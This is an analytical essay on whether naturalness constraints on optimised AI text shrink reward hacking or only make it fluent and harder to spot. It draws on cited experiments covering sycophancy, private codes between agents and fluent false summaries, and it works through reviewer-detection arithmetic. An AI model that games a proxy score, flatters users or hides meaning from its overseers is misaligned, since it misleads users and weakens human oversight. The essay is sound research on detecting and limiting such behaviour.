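# Do naturalness constraints on AI text remove exploitation or hide it?

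## Proxy scores, their exploits and the constraints that keep text natural

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities. Developers want the text to be valuable as well as plausible, so a summary should be accurate and an answer should be helpful. Measuring this true value is slow and expensive because a person has to read and judge the text, so developers instead optimise the model's output for a proxy score, which is a number that a computer can quickly assign to any text.

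A text can get a high proxy score and still be bad, and an optimiser that searches hard enough often finds such texts. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising a text's proxy score without raising its true value. In the crudest cases the high-scoring text is gibberish, which any reader can spot. Developers have responded with naturalness constraints, which are rules or penalties that keep optimised text close to ordinary language. The displacement claim is that these constraints move exploitation from the form of the text into its content, where it is harder to see. The opposing view, the shrinkage claim, is that they reduce the total exploitation an optimiser can reach.

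### Optimising text against a score

The oldest proxy scores are fixed formulas. ROUGE, long a standard measure for summaries, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Newer systems mostly use a reward model, a language model that developers train on human preferences to score any text. Others use an AI judge, which is instructed to grade text, or, for code and mathematics, a program that checks the final answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these as lossy compression. Each reduces the many qualities developers want to a single number, so a valid proof and an invented one can get the same score.

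The usual method for training a reward model comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. They then trained reward models so that the difference between the scores for two summaries predicts the log-odds that a person prefers the first. The models worked well but were biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

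Two common methods raise the proxy score of a model's text, and both rely only on that score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text, the text is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring texts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This repeats, often millions of times. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the weights. The model writes n texts, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

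The harmful errors in a score are those that rank a worse text above a better one. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if a score is too high by the same amount for every text, the best text still comes first, so that error can't be exploited.

### Where learned scores go wrong

A learned score errs most on text unlike the text it learned from. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* using Sudoku grids, which they treated as text because a computer can check exactly whether a grid is valid. They trained a classifier to identify valid grids, using only grids that ended in the digit 1, and it reached 96.5% accuracy on its test set. The classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. When they trained a generator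 by reinforcement learning with this classifier as the score, the average score rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of the grids were valid.

The same thing happened with real text. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser against a classifier that predicted whether a summary was faithful to its source. After training, over 90% of the summariser's outputs were empty or only one or two tokens long. The classifier had not learned to penalise such short summaries because its training data contained none under seven tokens.

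Proxy scores can also fail on ordinary text. In a translation experiment by the same group, human experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses in the training data as free of error. These labels were correct but had nothing to do with translation quality. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. The score overrated common punctuation that was already in the training data. Keeping text ordinary helps when a score fails on strange text, but there is no obvious reason why it should prevent this kind of error.

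The best-known early case of visible exploitation involves ROUGE, which scores a summary by how well its words match those of a human-written one. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one model to summarise news articles by imitating human summaries and another by reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone. The second scored higher on the main variant of ROUGE, 41.16 against 38.30. But when human raters marked summaries of 100 articles for readability from 1 to 10, the second model got 4.18 and the first got 6.76. One of the second model's summaries, of a motor-racing report, begins well but becomes incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00, while the first model's readable summary of the same article scored 41.58. Stray fragments lower a ROUGE score only slightly if enough of the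 words match, but readers could see the problem here without checking any facts about the race.

### Three constraints

**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text y of T tokens it is

perplexity(y) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | earlier tokens) ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If the average log-probability per token is −2, perplexity is e², about 7.4, as though the model were choosing among seven or so equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity limit discards any text above a chosen value. Low perplexity means that a text is predictable, which is a different thing from being good or even readable. Pang and colleagues note that repetitive text and absurdly short translations often have high probability. And when Stiennon and colleagues used log-probability to guess which of two summaries people would prefer, it did no better than a coin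 once both summaries came from models trained on human feedback.

A **KL penalty** compares two models instead of scoring one text. Write π for the model under optimisation and π_ref for the reference model, usually the same model before optimisation began. The developer then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the proxy score for output y on prompt x, and KL(π‖π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over texts that π writes. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. At β = 0 only the score counts.

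Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made early use of this penalty with a learned reward model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used it to keep the model in the region where the reward model's scores were still valid, and to keep the model's outputs varied. They also relied on it for coherence in their writing-style experiments, where they asked labellers to judge only how happy or how vivid a passage was. For the happy passages, of at most 24 tokens, they adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). At that divergence, the typical passage is about 22,000 times as probable under the new model as under the old one. The penalty discourages divergence without forbidding it, and Ziegler and colleagues found that a larger divergence gave higher scores but less natural text.

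The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained under a KL penalty mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred the output to human-written summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. No filter for strange text would have flagged the summaries, because they were in good English. It is arguable whether this was exploitation, since by the researchers' own count 55 of 60 copied summaries were accurate, far more than their other models managed.

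A **fluency score** makes naturalness part of the objective. The developer picks a measure f of how well a text reads and either adds it to the proxy score r, maximising r + λ·f, or sets a floor and accepts only texts with f above it. With an added term, a high enough r can outweigh a low f. A floor prevents this but doesn't distinguish between texts that pass. The measure could be a language model's log-probability, a judge's grade, or a classifier that tries to tell the model's text from human text, which Pang and colleagues discuss as a remedy.

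Paulus and colleagues built an early relative of this. They mixed the ROUGE objective with the ordinary imitation loss,

L = γ · L_RL + (1 − γ) · L_ML,

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss and L_ML is small when the model gives high probability to the human-written summary. So the second term never grades the model's own output; it keeps pulling the model back towards how people write. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) uses a mixed loss for the same stated purpose, readability. In the experiment by Paulus and colleagues it worked. Readability went from 4.18 to 7.04 and ROUGE slipped only from 41.16 to 39.87. Relevance, which raters marked separately, rose from 6.32 to 7.45, so the gain went beyond tidier sentences.

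The mixed model's summary of the motor-racing report consists of whole sentences, one of which reads "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain." In the article, the team-mates are Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, and the 11 races are those since the two collided in Belgium. The error can't be attributed to the optimiser, because the pure imitator's summary of the same article also contains an invention. But the sentence is grammatical, and a reader has to check the article to learn that it is false.

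### What each constraint controls

Perplexity belongs to a single text and KL divergence to a whole distribution of texts. An identity connects them:

KL(π‖π_ref) = (average surprise of π's texts to the reference model) − (entropy of π).

The surprise of a text is its length times the logarithm of its perplexity, and entropy measures how varied the outputs are. Two invented cases show how much these measures can diverge.

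Suppose a model answers every prompt with the same bland sentence of 20 tokens, at 2 nats of surprise per token. Its perplexity is 7.4, which passes any reasonable filter. But its entropy is zero, so its divergence from the reference model is the full 40 nats, and a KL penalty would be large. Now suppose another model behaves like the reference model 99 times in 100 and otherwise prints a fixed string of gibberish, 20 tokens at 7.5 nats each. Its divergence is only about 1.4 nats. A perplexity filter would catch the gibberish every time, but a KL penalty might well be too small to deter it if the gibberish scored high enough.

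A fluency term or floor, such as one based on perplexity, is applied to one text at a time. It is also another proxy with errors that can be exploited.

Some developers optimise the prompt, the standing instructions given before each task, instead of the model. They often cap how much of the prompt may change in each round. Wahi argues that such an edit budget is only loosely analogous to a KL penalty, because it limits the instructions and not the resulting behaviour. One added line can change most of what a model writes, and a long addition can change almost nothing. The budget also doesn't limit the perplexity of any given output. In Wahi's example from a production system, a revised prompt led the model to use vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The share of outputs that passed the judge's check of their reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at finding actual defects did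 not change. The exploit did not require strange text, though this is a single reported case and not a controlled experiment.

Best-of-n sampling comes with a naturalness constraint that nobody has to add, since every text it returns is one that the reference model wrote. Its divergence has a simple formula. Rank the reference model's possible outputs by score, and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given output. For a single draw u is spread evenly between 0 and 1; for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1). The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over that density is

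log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Reaching the 10 nats of the happy passages would take about 60,000 draws. Researchers commonly quoted the formula as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same text twice in n draws, as with long answers. But for a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

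Best-of-n sampling can return rare exploits even when the divergence is small. If one output in 1,000 is an exploit with the top score, best-of-16 returns an exploit 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. If the exploit is already common, a few draws are enough to find it.

### Four questions that need separate answers

The displacement and shrinkage claims sound like contradictories. They are partly answers to different questions:

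1. Do the exploits that survive a constraint lie in the content of the text? This concerns their kind and implies nothing about how many there are.
2. Does the constraint reduce the number of exploits? Even this has two readings, because the exploits that exist within the permitted range and the ones that a given optimiser actually finds can differ widely.
3. Is each surviving exploit harder to detect, and for whom? A hurried labeller, an expert with the source open and an automated monitor may give three different answers.
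4. Does the true value end up higher than it would have been without the constraint? Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation improved summaries and heavy optimisation made them worse, so the answer can depend on how hard the developer pushes.

A naturalness constraint can reduce the total number of exploits while increasing the number that reviewers miss. Suppose 1,000 unconstrained outputs contain 100 exploits, 96 of them gibberish, and reviewers catch all the gibberish and half of the rest. They miss two exploits. If a constraint cuts the total to 20, all of them fluent, and reviewers again catch half, they miss ten. With no reviewers, the same constraint would have cut the number getting through from 100 to 20.

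## The case that naturalness constraints hide exploitation

The displacement claim rests on an argument in four steps:

1. A proxy score has errors on fluent text as well as on gibberish.
2. A naturalness constraint doesn't correct those errors, so an optimiser still gains by finding them.
3. Because the constraint makes gibberish expensive or forbids it, the optimiser ends up with exploits that read as ordinary text.
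4. Gibberish used to alert developers that something had gone wrong. Without it they inspect less and miss more.

The works closest to this argument each support one or two of its steps. None concludes that a constraint increases the amount of unnoticed exploitation.

### Errors on fluent text

Wang and colleagues explain the first step with their proxy compression hypothesis, which builds on their description of scores as lossy compression. If z stands for all the features that the true value of a text depends on, an evaluator computes a score

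e(x, y) = C(z; x, y),

where C is the compression. Outputs with the same score form an equivalence class, and the score cannot separate the good members of a class from the bad ones. Fluency does not help here, since a class can consist entirely of well-written answers, some true and some false.

If a true answer and a false one get the same score, optimisation does not favour the false one. The hypothesis therefore needs a second part, which Wang and colleagues call amplification. Training pushes a model towards the easiest way to score highly, and inventing a plausible proof is often easier than finding a valid one. The third part is co-adaptation. Developers repair the evaluator and train the model against the repaired version, and the same pressure may reappear somewhere less visible.

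This framework organises evidence but doesn't prove that any particular score has fluent exploits. Wahi points out that a single number can rank every output for a task correctly, which makes the compression harmless. But real scores often overrate ordinary features of text, such as the ellipses and long summaries described earlier. Wang and colleagues add the example of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Human raters tend to favour answers that affirm their own views, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to overrate agreement, and a model can agree with a user's mistake in ordinary language.

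### What the constraint does to the search

For a KL penalty, the second and third steps follow from a formula. Ziegler and colleagues give the model that maximises the penalised objective as

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If the reference model is equally likely to write two answers, a and b, the optimised model writes them in the ratio exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). For a given β, this ratio depends only on their proxy scores. If a is false but scores one point higher than b, and β is 0.5, the model writes a about 7.4 times as often as b. Raising β brings the ratio closer to 1 but never makes b more likely than a. It also weakens the model's preference for the better answer when the scores are right.

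The KL penalty does discourage some exploits more than others. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its answers. A model that always agrees, and is otherwise unchanged, diverges from the reference by −log 0.2, or 1.6 nats. A model that always prints a fixed string of gibberish, 20 tokens at 7.5 nats each, diverges by 150 nats. A penalty strong enough to rule out the gibberish may hardly affect the flattery. Wang and colleagues make the general point that KL divergence measures how far probabilities have moved, not whether the content got better or worse. The difference is even greater with a perplexity limit, which doesn't penalize fluent flattery at all.

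Training runs give some support to the second step. In an experiment reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model against an AI judge that graded without reasoning first, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge, standing in for the true value, found similar reward hacking at every weight. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), increasing the penalty did suppress reward hacking, but accuracy then stayed within three points of the untrained model's. The penalty had prevented most learning, as the formula predicts for large β.

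Ziegler and colleagues saw the third step by accident. When they trained a model on a mock version of their happy-passages task without a KL penalty, it produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Later, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text too, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit passages very low, and the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The cause was a broken score rather than a subtle flaw in a working one, and anyone who read the output would have noticed the problem. But the case shows that a penalty can keep text fluent while optimisation ruins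 its content.

### Agents that drifted away from English

The best precedent for the displacement claim comes from around 2019, before most work on reward hacking in chatbots. Several groups trained pairs of models, or agents, to solve a task by sending each other messages in English. The reward depended on success at the task, and the messages gradually stopped being English that a person could understand. The researchers called this language drift, and some of them tried to stop it with naturalness constraints.

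In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used a translation game in which one agent translated a French sentence into English and a second translated that English into German. After each agent had learned to translate, the researchers trained them jointly to make the correct German sentence more probable. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

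The researchers next added a fluency score, the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model. With this constraint, English BLEU recovered to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on the texts that model was trained on, and German BLEU rose by another two or three points.

The constraint mainly improved the agent's use of determiners, such as "the" and "a". When the reference translation contained a determiner, the agent produced it 57% of the time if trained without the constraint and 72% if trained with it. The rate rose only from 38% to 39% for nouns and from 17% to 18% for verbs, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. One test sentence describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. Without the constraint, the English message was "a old teaching black watching on the table" followed by more repetitions of "table". With the constraint, it was "a old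 man in a jacket looking on the table". The second message is far better English, but it omits the colour of the jacket, and so does the German.

The constrained agent also overused quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in image captions. So the fluency score, too, had an error that the agent could exploit.

Lee and colleagues concluded that a naturalness constraint of this kind constrains syntax but not meaning. Adding a reward for messages that matched a picture of the scene helped most. With both rewards, recall of adjectives returned to 33% and recall of verbs rose to 26%. The picture reward also seems to have stopped agents from giving words private meanings. One model had used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where "child" belonged, and the second agent could still translate it correctly into German. The researchers saw fewer such swaps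 with the fluency score and none after adding the picture reward. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) found a similar split between fluency and meaning with a different remedy, in which student models repeatedly imitate a teacher. The sentences became less surprising to a language model, with an 11% improvement in negative log-likelihood, but matched their images no better.

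*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) separated three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. Semantic drift is a loss of literal accuracy, as when an agent uses "tree" to mean the ground. Pragmatic drift is a difference between how the agents interpret a message and how a person interprets it.

In their game, a speaker saw two similar cartoon scenes and described one so that a listener could pick it out. The speaker began as an image captioner trained on human descriptions. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the listener, another model learning alongside it, chose the right picture. Afterwards they tested the same speaker with human listeners, who would be right half the time by guessing.

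| Speaker | Log-probability of message | Log-probability given the picture | Success with model listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner before game training | −8.6 | −7.7 | 77% | 78% |
| After game training, no KL penalty | −442.0 | −279.6 | 82% | 62% |
| After game training, with KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 79% | 69% |

The first column of figures measures structural drift and the second semantic drift, and the KL penalty nearly eliminated both. The researchers used the gap between success with the model listener and success with people as a proxy for pragmatic drift. The penalty halved this gap, from 20 points to 10. In two other designs, a stronger language term hardly changed the gap, which went from 23 points to 21 in one and from 11 to 13 in the other.

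Compared with the captioner, the speaker trained on the game under the penalty scored two points higher on the proxy and nine points lower on success with people, while its messages stayed close to ordinary English. That fits the definition of a fluent exploit. But people understood this speaker better than the one trained without a penalty, so the same table also supports the shrinkage claim.

The penalty did more to preserve word meaning here than the fluency score did for Lee and colleagues, probably because the two reference models had different inputs. The captioner was given the target picture, so staying close to it kept the message about that picture. The language model in the translation game was given only the English sentence. Modern KL penalties are more like the captioner penalty because the reference model is given the user's prompt, while a perplexity limit computed on the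 answer alone is more like the fluency score.

Lazaridou and colleagues then asked whether pragmatic drift could occur without the other two kinds. They made the speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. As they let more parts of the two agents learn from the game, success with the model listener rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the model listener picked the right one. The agents had apparently attached some extra meaning to the caption, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Neither a fluency test nor a fact-check would flag that message.

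The four-point drop is small, and it came from a game in which the speaker and listener learned together, so they could develop a private code. In ordinary training, a developer usually keeps the reward model fixed during a run. When the researchers retrained the KL-penalised speaker against a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, success with people rose from 69% to 75%. Lazaridou and colleagues called pragmatic drift the most severe kind of drift and perhaps the hardest to detect automatically, but they did not claim that the language constraint causes it.

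### Counting the exploits that reviewers miss

The fourth step is about detection. The earlier invented example showed that reviewers can miss more exploits even after a constraint has reduced the total. A second one shows how many exploits the constraint must remove to avoid this. Suppose a model trained without a constraint produces 100 exploits, of which 90 are gibberish and 10 are fluent. Reviewers catch 99% of the gibberish exploits and 40% of the fluent ones, so they miss about 7 in all (0.9 gibberish and 6 fluent). With a constraint, the model produces only 50 exploits, but all of them are fluent, so reviewers miss 30, more than four times as many as before.

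In general, let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of exploits before and after the constraint, and d₀ and d₁ the fractions that reviewers catch. More exploits get past the reviewers after the constraint if

N₁(1 − d₁) > N₀(1 − d₀).

In the example, N₀ is 100, d₀ is 0.931 and d₁ is 0.4. The two sides are equal when N₁ = 6.9/0.6 = 11.5. The constraint therefore has to remove about 88% of exploits before reviewers miss fewer than they did without it.

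The break-even point is the original 10 fluent exploits plus 1.5, which is 90 × 0.01/0.6. If the constraint deleted the gibberish and left the fluent exploits unchanged, reviewers would miss 6, slightly fewer than before. Missed exploits increase only if the optimiser finds new fluent exploits to replace the gibberish. Training or searching under the constraint can cause this, but a filter that discards strange outputs from a finished model cannot do so by itself.

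Missed exploits could also increase even if the number of fluent ones stays at 10. Gibberish may have made reviewers suspicious, so they read the fluent outputs more carefully. If their catch rate on fluent exploits falls from 40% to below 31% once the gibberish is gone, they will miss more exploits in total than before.

Gibberish can also reveal that a whole training run has gone wrong. Suppose the exploits in the example are scattered among 1,000 outputs and a developer reads 20 at random. The chance of recognising at least one exploit is about 86% without the constraint and about 33% with it. A developer who recognises one exploit can stop the run and repair the score, which removes many exploits nobody has read.

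All these catch rates are made up. Wen and colleagues have measured how often human evaluators accept wrong answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether a KL penalty hides reward hacking from monitors that read a model's reasoning.

### What the argument assumes

**The optimiser can reach fluent exploits.** Wahi distinguishes the behaviour a model could in principle represent from the behaviour a particular optimiser finds. A score may have thousands of fluent errors that no training run discovers. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, researchers removed examples of hacking from the data used to fine-tune a model, and hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The loophole was still there, but the model had no habit of using it that training could reinforce. In the detection example, a constrained optimiser that finds 11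 or fewer fluent exploits leaves reviewers better off.

Reach also depends on how close the exploits are to the reference model's normal behaviour. Wahi notes that a score can already be badly wrong near that behaviour, in which case an optimiser only has to make something the model already does more frequent. The displacement argument is strongest for exploits of this kind, such as flattery and padding, and weaker for those that need a long chain of unusual choices.

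Some accounts of the field treated strange text as the main symptom of exploitation. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes reward overoptimisation as a model exploiting flaws in the reward model to generate nonsensical text, and recommends a KL penalty as a remedy. A developer who thinks of the problem this way could easily conclude that it has gone once the nonsense disappears.

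Other developers watch for more than gibberish. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends reading the highest-scoring outputs and watching for steadily longer answers, falling diversity, and a reward-model score that rises while the win rate against a baseline stays flat. A flat win rate can expose fluent exploits if whoever judges the comparisons isn't fooled by them. A team that relies on these signals loses less of its ability to detect exploitation when gibberish disappears.

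An anomaly also doesn't help if nobody can respond to it. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep while their model with the reversed reward was training, and they discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run. In the same project they missed the summariser's habit of copying whole sentences, which they blamed partly on how hard it was to check labels as they came in.

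This case assumes that nobody adds a check of the content. The picture reward in the translation game was such a check, and it recovered much of what the fluency score had missed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a newer one that looks for suspicious patterns in a model's outputs during training and penalizes them as they appear. The penalties suppressed patterns that otherwise spread to most responses, but the method can only find what the model writes out explicitly across a series of outputs.

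In the same work, retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours did not prevent reward hacking. The retrained model's accuracy on its test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original, so a check on content can also add little. In the detection example, reviewers and checks together would have to catch more than 86% of the 50 remaining fluent exploits, instead of 40%, to let through fewer than before the constraint.

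## The case that naturalness constraints shrink what can be exploited

Even if proxy scores are sometimes wrong about fluent text, an optimiser confined to ordinary language has much less to exploit as long as the scores are wrong sufficiently more often, or by sufficiently more, on strange text.

### Scores are most reliable near their training data

A reward model learns from a finite set of texts and extrapolates when it scores very different ones. If the reference model writes text like that training set, keeping the optimised model close to the reference model avoids the reward model's worst errors. This is the support argument ("support" is the statistical term for the region a distribution covers). The Sudoku classifier, which made almost all its errors on grids unlike its training data, is an extreme case.

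Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained small reward models to reproduce the preferences of a larger gold reward model, then optimised a chatbot against them. The small models also learned which tokens could follow which in their training data, and an answer counted as supported if it contained no token that this data ruled out. The researchers paired each answer with one from the unoptimised chatbot. The small and gold models gave the higher score to the same answer in 75.91% of pairs when the answers were supported and 58.10% when they were not, compared with 50% for guessing.

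The comparison may exaggerate the effect of strangeness, because unsupported answers became more common later in training, after the optimiser had been favouring whatever the small reward model overrated. Even on supported answers, the two models disagreed about nearly one pair in four, which leaves plenty of fluent text to exploit.

Dai and colleagues then changed the training to give every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leave the values of supported tokens unchanged. The gold score rose throughout training, whereas most of the other methods they tried over-optimised the proxy. Much of the exploitation in this set-up therefore seems to have depended on text unlike the reward model's training data.

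That result supports the shrinkage claim more than it supports KL penalties, because the region near the reference model isn't necessarily where the reward model is accurate. Dai and colleagues found that training with a KL penalty went wrong at smaller divergences from the reference model than training with their own method, so the penalty was reliable only close to that model.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) treat KL divergence as a rough sign of how uncertain a score is. They argue that relying on it makes developers too trusting of some models and too suspicious of others. They instead retrain the reward model to give lower scores to the outputs that best-of-n sampling selects with it, while still fitting the human preference data. Summaries selected with the retrained model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with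 the original. They also trained a summariser by reinforcement learning against the new reward model, with no KL penalty. It ended up far from the reference model and still performed well, so some of the text that a KL penalty excludes is good.

### A ceiling on expected harm

The support argument depends on where a score's errors lie. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, found a guarantee that holds wherever the errors lie. She proposed an optimiser called a quantilizer, which ranks possible outputs by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best-scoring tenth of what the reference model would write.

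A quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the probability and rescales it to add up to one, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

π(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q.

Let h(y) be the harm that output y does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(y) and adding over all outputs gives

Σ π(y)·h(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π_ref(y)·h(y).

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm from the reference model. The derivation doesn't use the proxy score, so the bound holds however wrong the score is. If the reference model gives a dangerously false answer to one prompt in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer does so for at most one in 1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer for at most one in 100. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the same multiples of 10 and 100.

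No weaker rule gives the same protection, because if a method makes even one output more than 1/q times as likely, all the harm might lie in that output. Among methods that stay within the cap, the quantilizer gets the highest proxy score because it gives the best-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar ceiling. It can only return a text that appears among its n draws, and a text's chance of appearing there is at most n times its probability in a single draw. So expected harm is at most n times the reference model's. The earlier example of best-of-16, with one top-scoring exploit in 1,000 outputs, almost reaches this ceiling. Best-of-n also takes n times as much computation as drawing a single text. According to a researcher in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a model to act as a quantilizer directly is an open problem.

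Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the ceiling into a guarantee about true value. Assume that the proxy score never underrates an output and overrates the reference model's outputs by k on average. Then

average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q.

If k = 0.2 and a reference model's outputs average 5 on the proxy, their average true value is 4.8. If a 0.1-quantilizer raises the proxy average to 8, the average true value is at least 8 − 0.2/0.1 = 6, a guaranteed improvement over 4.8. If a 0.01-quantilizer raises the proxy average to 9, the guaranteed minimum is only 9 − 0.2/0.01 = −11, which is worthless. Moderate optimisation of a score can therefore be provably safe even when nobody has located the score's errors, but heavier optimisation of the same score has no useful guarantee.

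If a score can underrate outputs without limit, serious harms in the reference model's outputs may be offset, on average, by equally large benefits that the score misses. A quantilizer could then multiply the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that in this case only plain imitation of the reference model has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed proxy score. In all three, quantilizers achieved a higher true score than a fully optimised agent. They did substantially better than plain imitation in only one control task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two environments. None of these tasks involved text. The results suggest that a cap can prevent most of the damage from a bad score but still deliver little of the gain developers wanted from optimising.

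### KL penalties as Bayesian updating

Language-model developers more often use a KL penalty than a quantilizer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave this penalty a justification of its own. Bayesian inference starts from prior probabilities, multiplies each by the strength of the evidence for it, and rescales the results into posterior probabilities. The formula given earlier for the model that maximises the KL-penalised objective has the same form: π* = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the proxy score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof briefly. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives

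E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, so the right side is highest when π equals π*. Training under a KL penalty is therefore an attempt to approximate a Bayesian posterior.

This reading explains why rare exploits tend to stay rare. The odds of an exploit after optimisation are its prior odds times exp(score advantage/β). With β = 0.5, an exploit that the reference model produces once in a million answers must score about 6.9 points above the alternatives to make up half of all answers, while one it produces once in five answers needs an advantage of only 0.7 points.

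Apart from preventing exploitation, the KL penalty also preserves the variety and fluency of the original model. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest, so a model trained to write poems would write only one. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports a small experiment in which a model was trained to avoid text that a classifier rated as toxic. The model's typical outputs included "member member" and "contributor contributor" without a KL penalty, and "world leader" and "college professor" with one.

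The evidence can still be wrong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy, that language models can exploit its errors, and that the theory offers little help in choosing β.

Any benefit may also come less from the penalty itself than from keeping the model close to the original. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has diverged by a chosen amount.

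### Exploits that people can read

A person can check a claim only after understanding it, whether by fact-checking it, comparing it with a source or questioning the author. The constrained summariser's sentence about Button being Hamilton's team-mate, described earlier, is false, and a reader with the article can see that in a minute. "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." isn't definite enough to be true or false.

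A supporter of the displacement claim can reply that anyone can discard gibberish without fact-checking it. This is a good reply if the aim is to discard bad outputs, but a weaker one if the aim is to repair the score, because a readable exploit shows much more precisely what the score got wrong. Ziegler and colleagues could name and count their summarisers' habit of copying whole sentences, whereas the gibberish from the same project showed only that the score failed on strings of that sort. Naming an exploit doesn't guarantee a repair, but it gives developers something to test for.

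Text also can't be thrown away when a system depends on it. The translation agents privately used "punk" to mean "child", which would have misled a person reading the messages even though the system kept working. Text like this can carry information that no reviewer can access, and a fluency score made such swaps rarer.

The support argument also applies to automated reviewers. An AI judge used as a second check is a learned model, so it is likely to be more accurate on ordinary prose than on strings unlike anything in its training data. Some reward models give high scores to gibberish that attackers have constructed. Keeping text natural therefore protects the accuracy of both the original score and later checks. Whether reviewers catch fluent errors is a separate empirical question.

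### Where the guarantees are weak

The quantilizer ceiling is useful only if the reference model rarely does harm. If the reference model already agrees with users' mistakes in 20% of its answers, the ceiling for a 0.1-quantilizer is 200%, which would allow it to agree with mistakes in every answer. MIRI concedes that the method depends strongly on the choice of reference distribution and works badly where ordinary actions often turn out very well or very badly.

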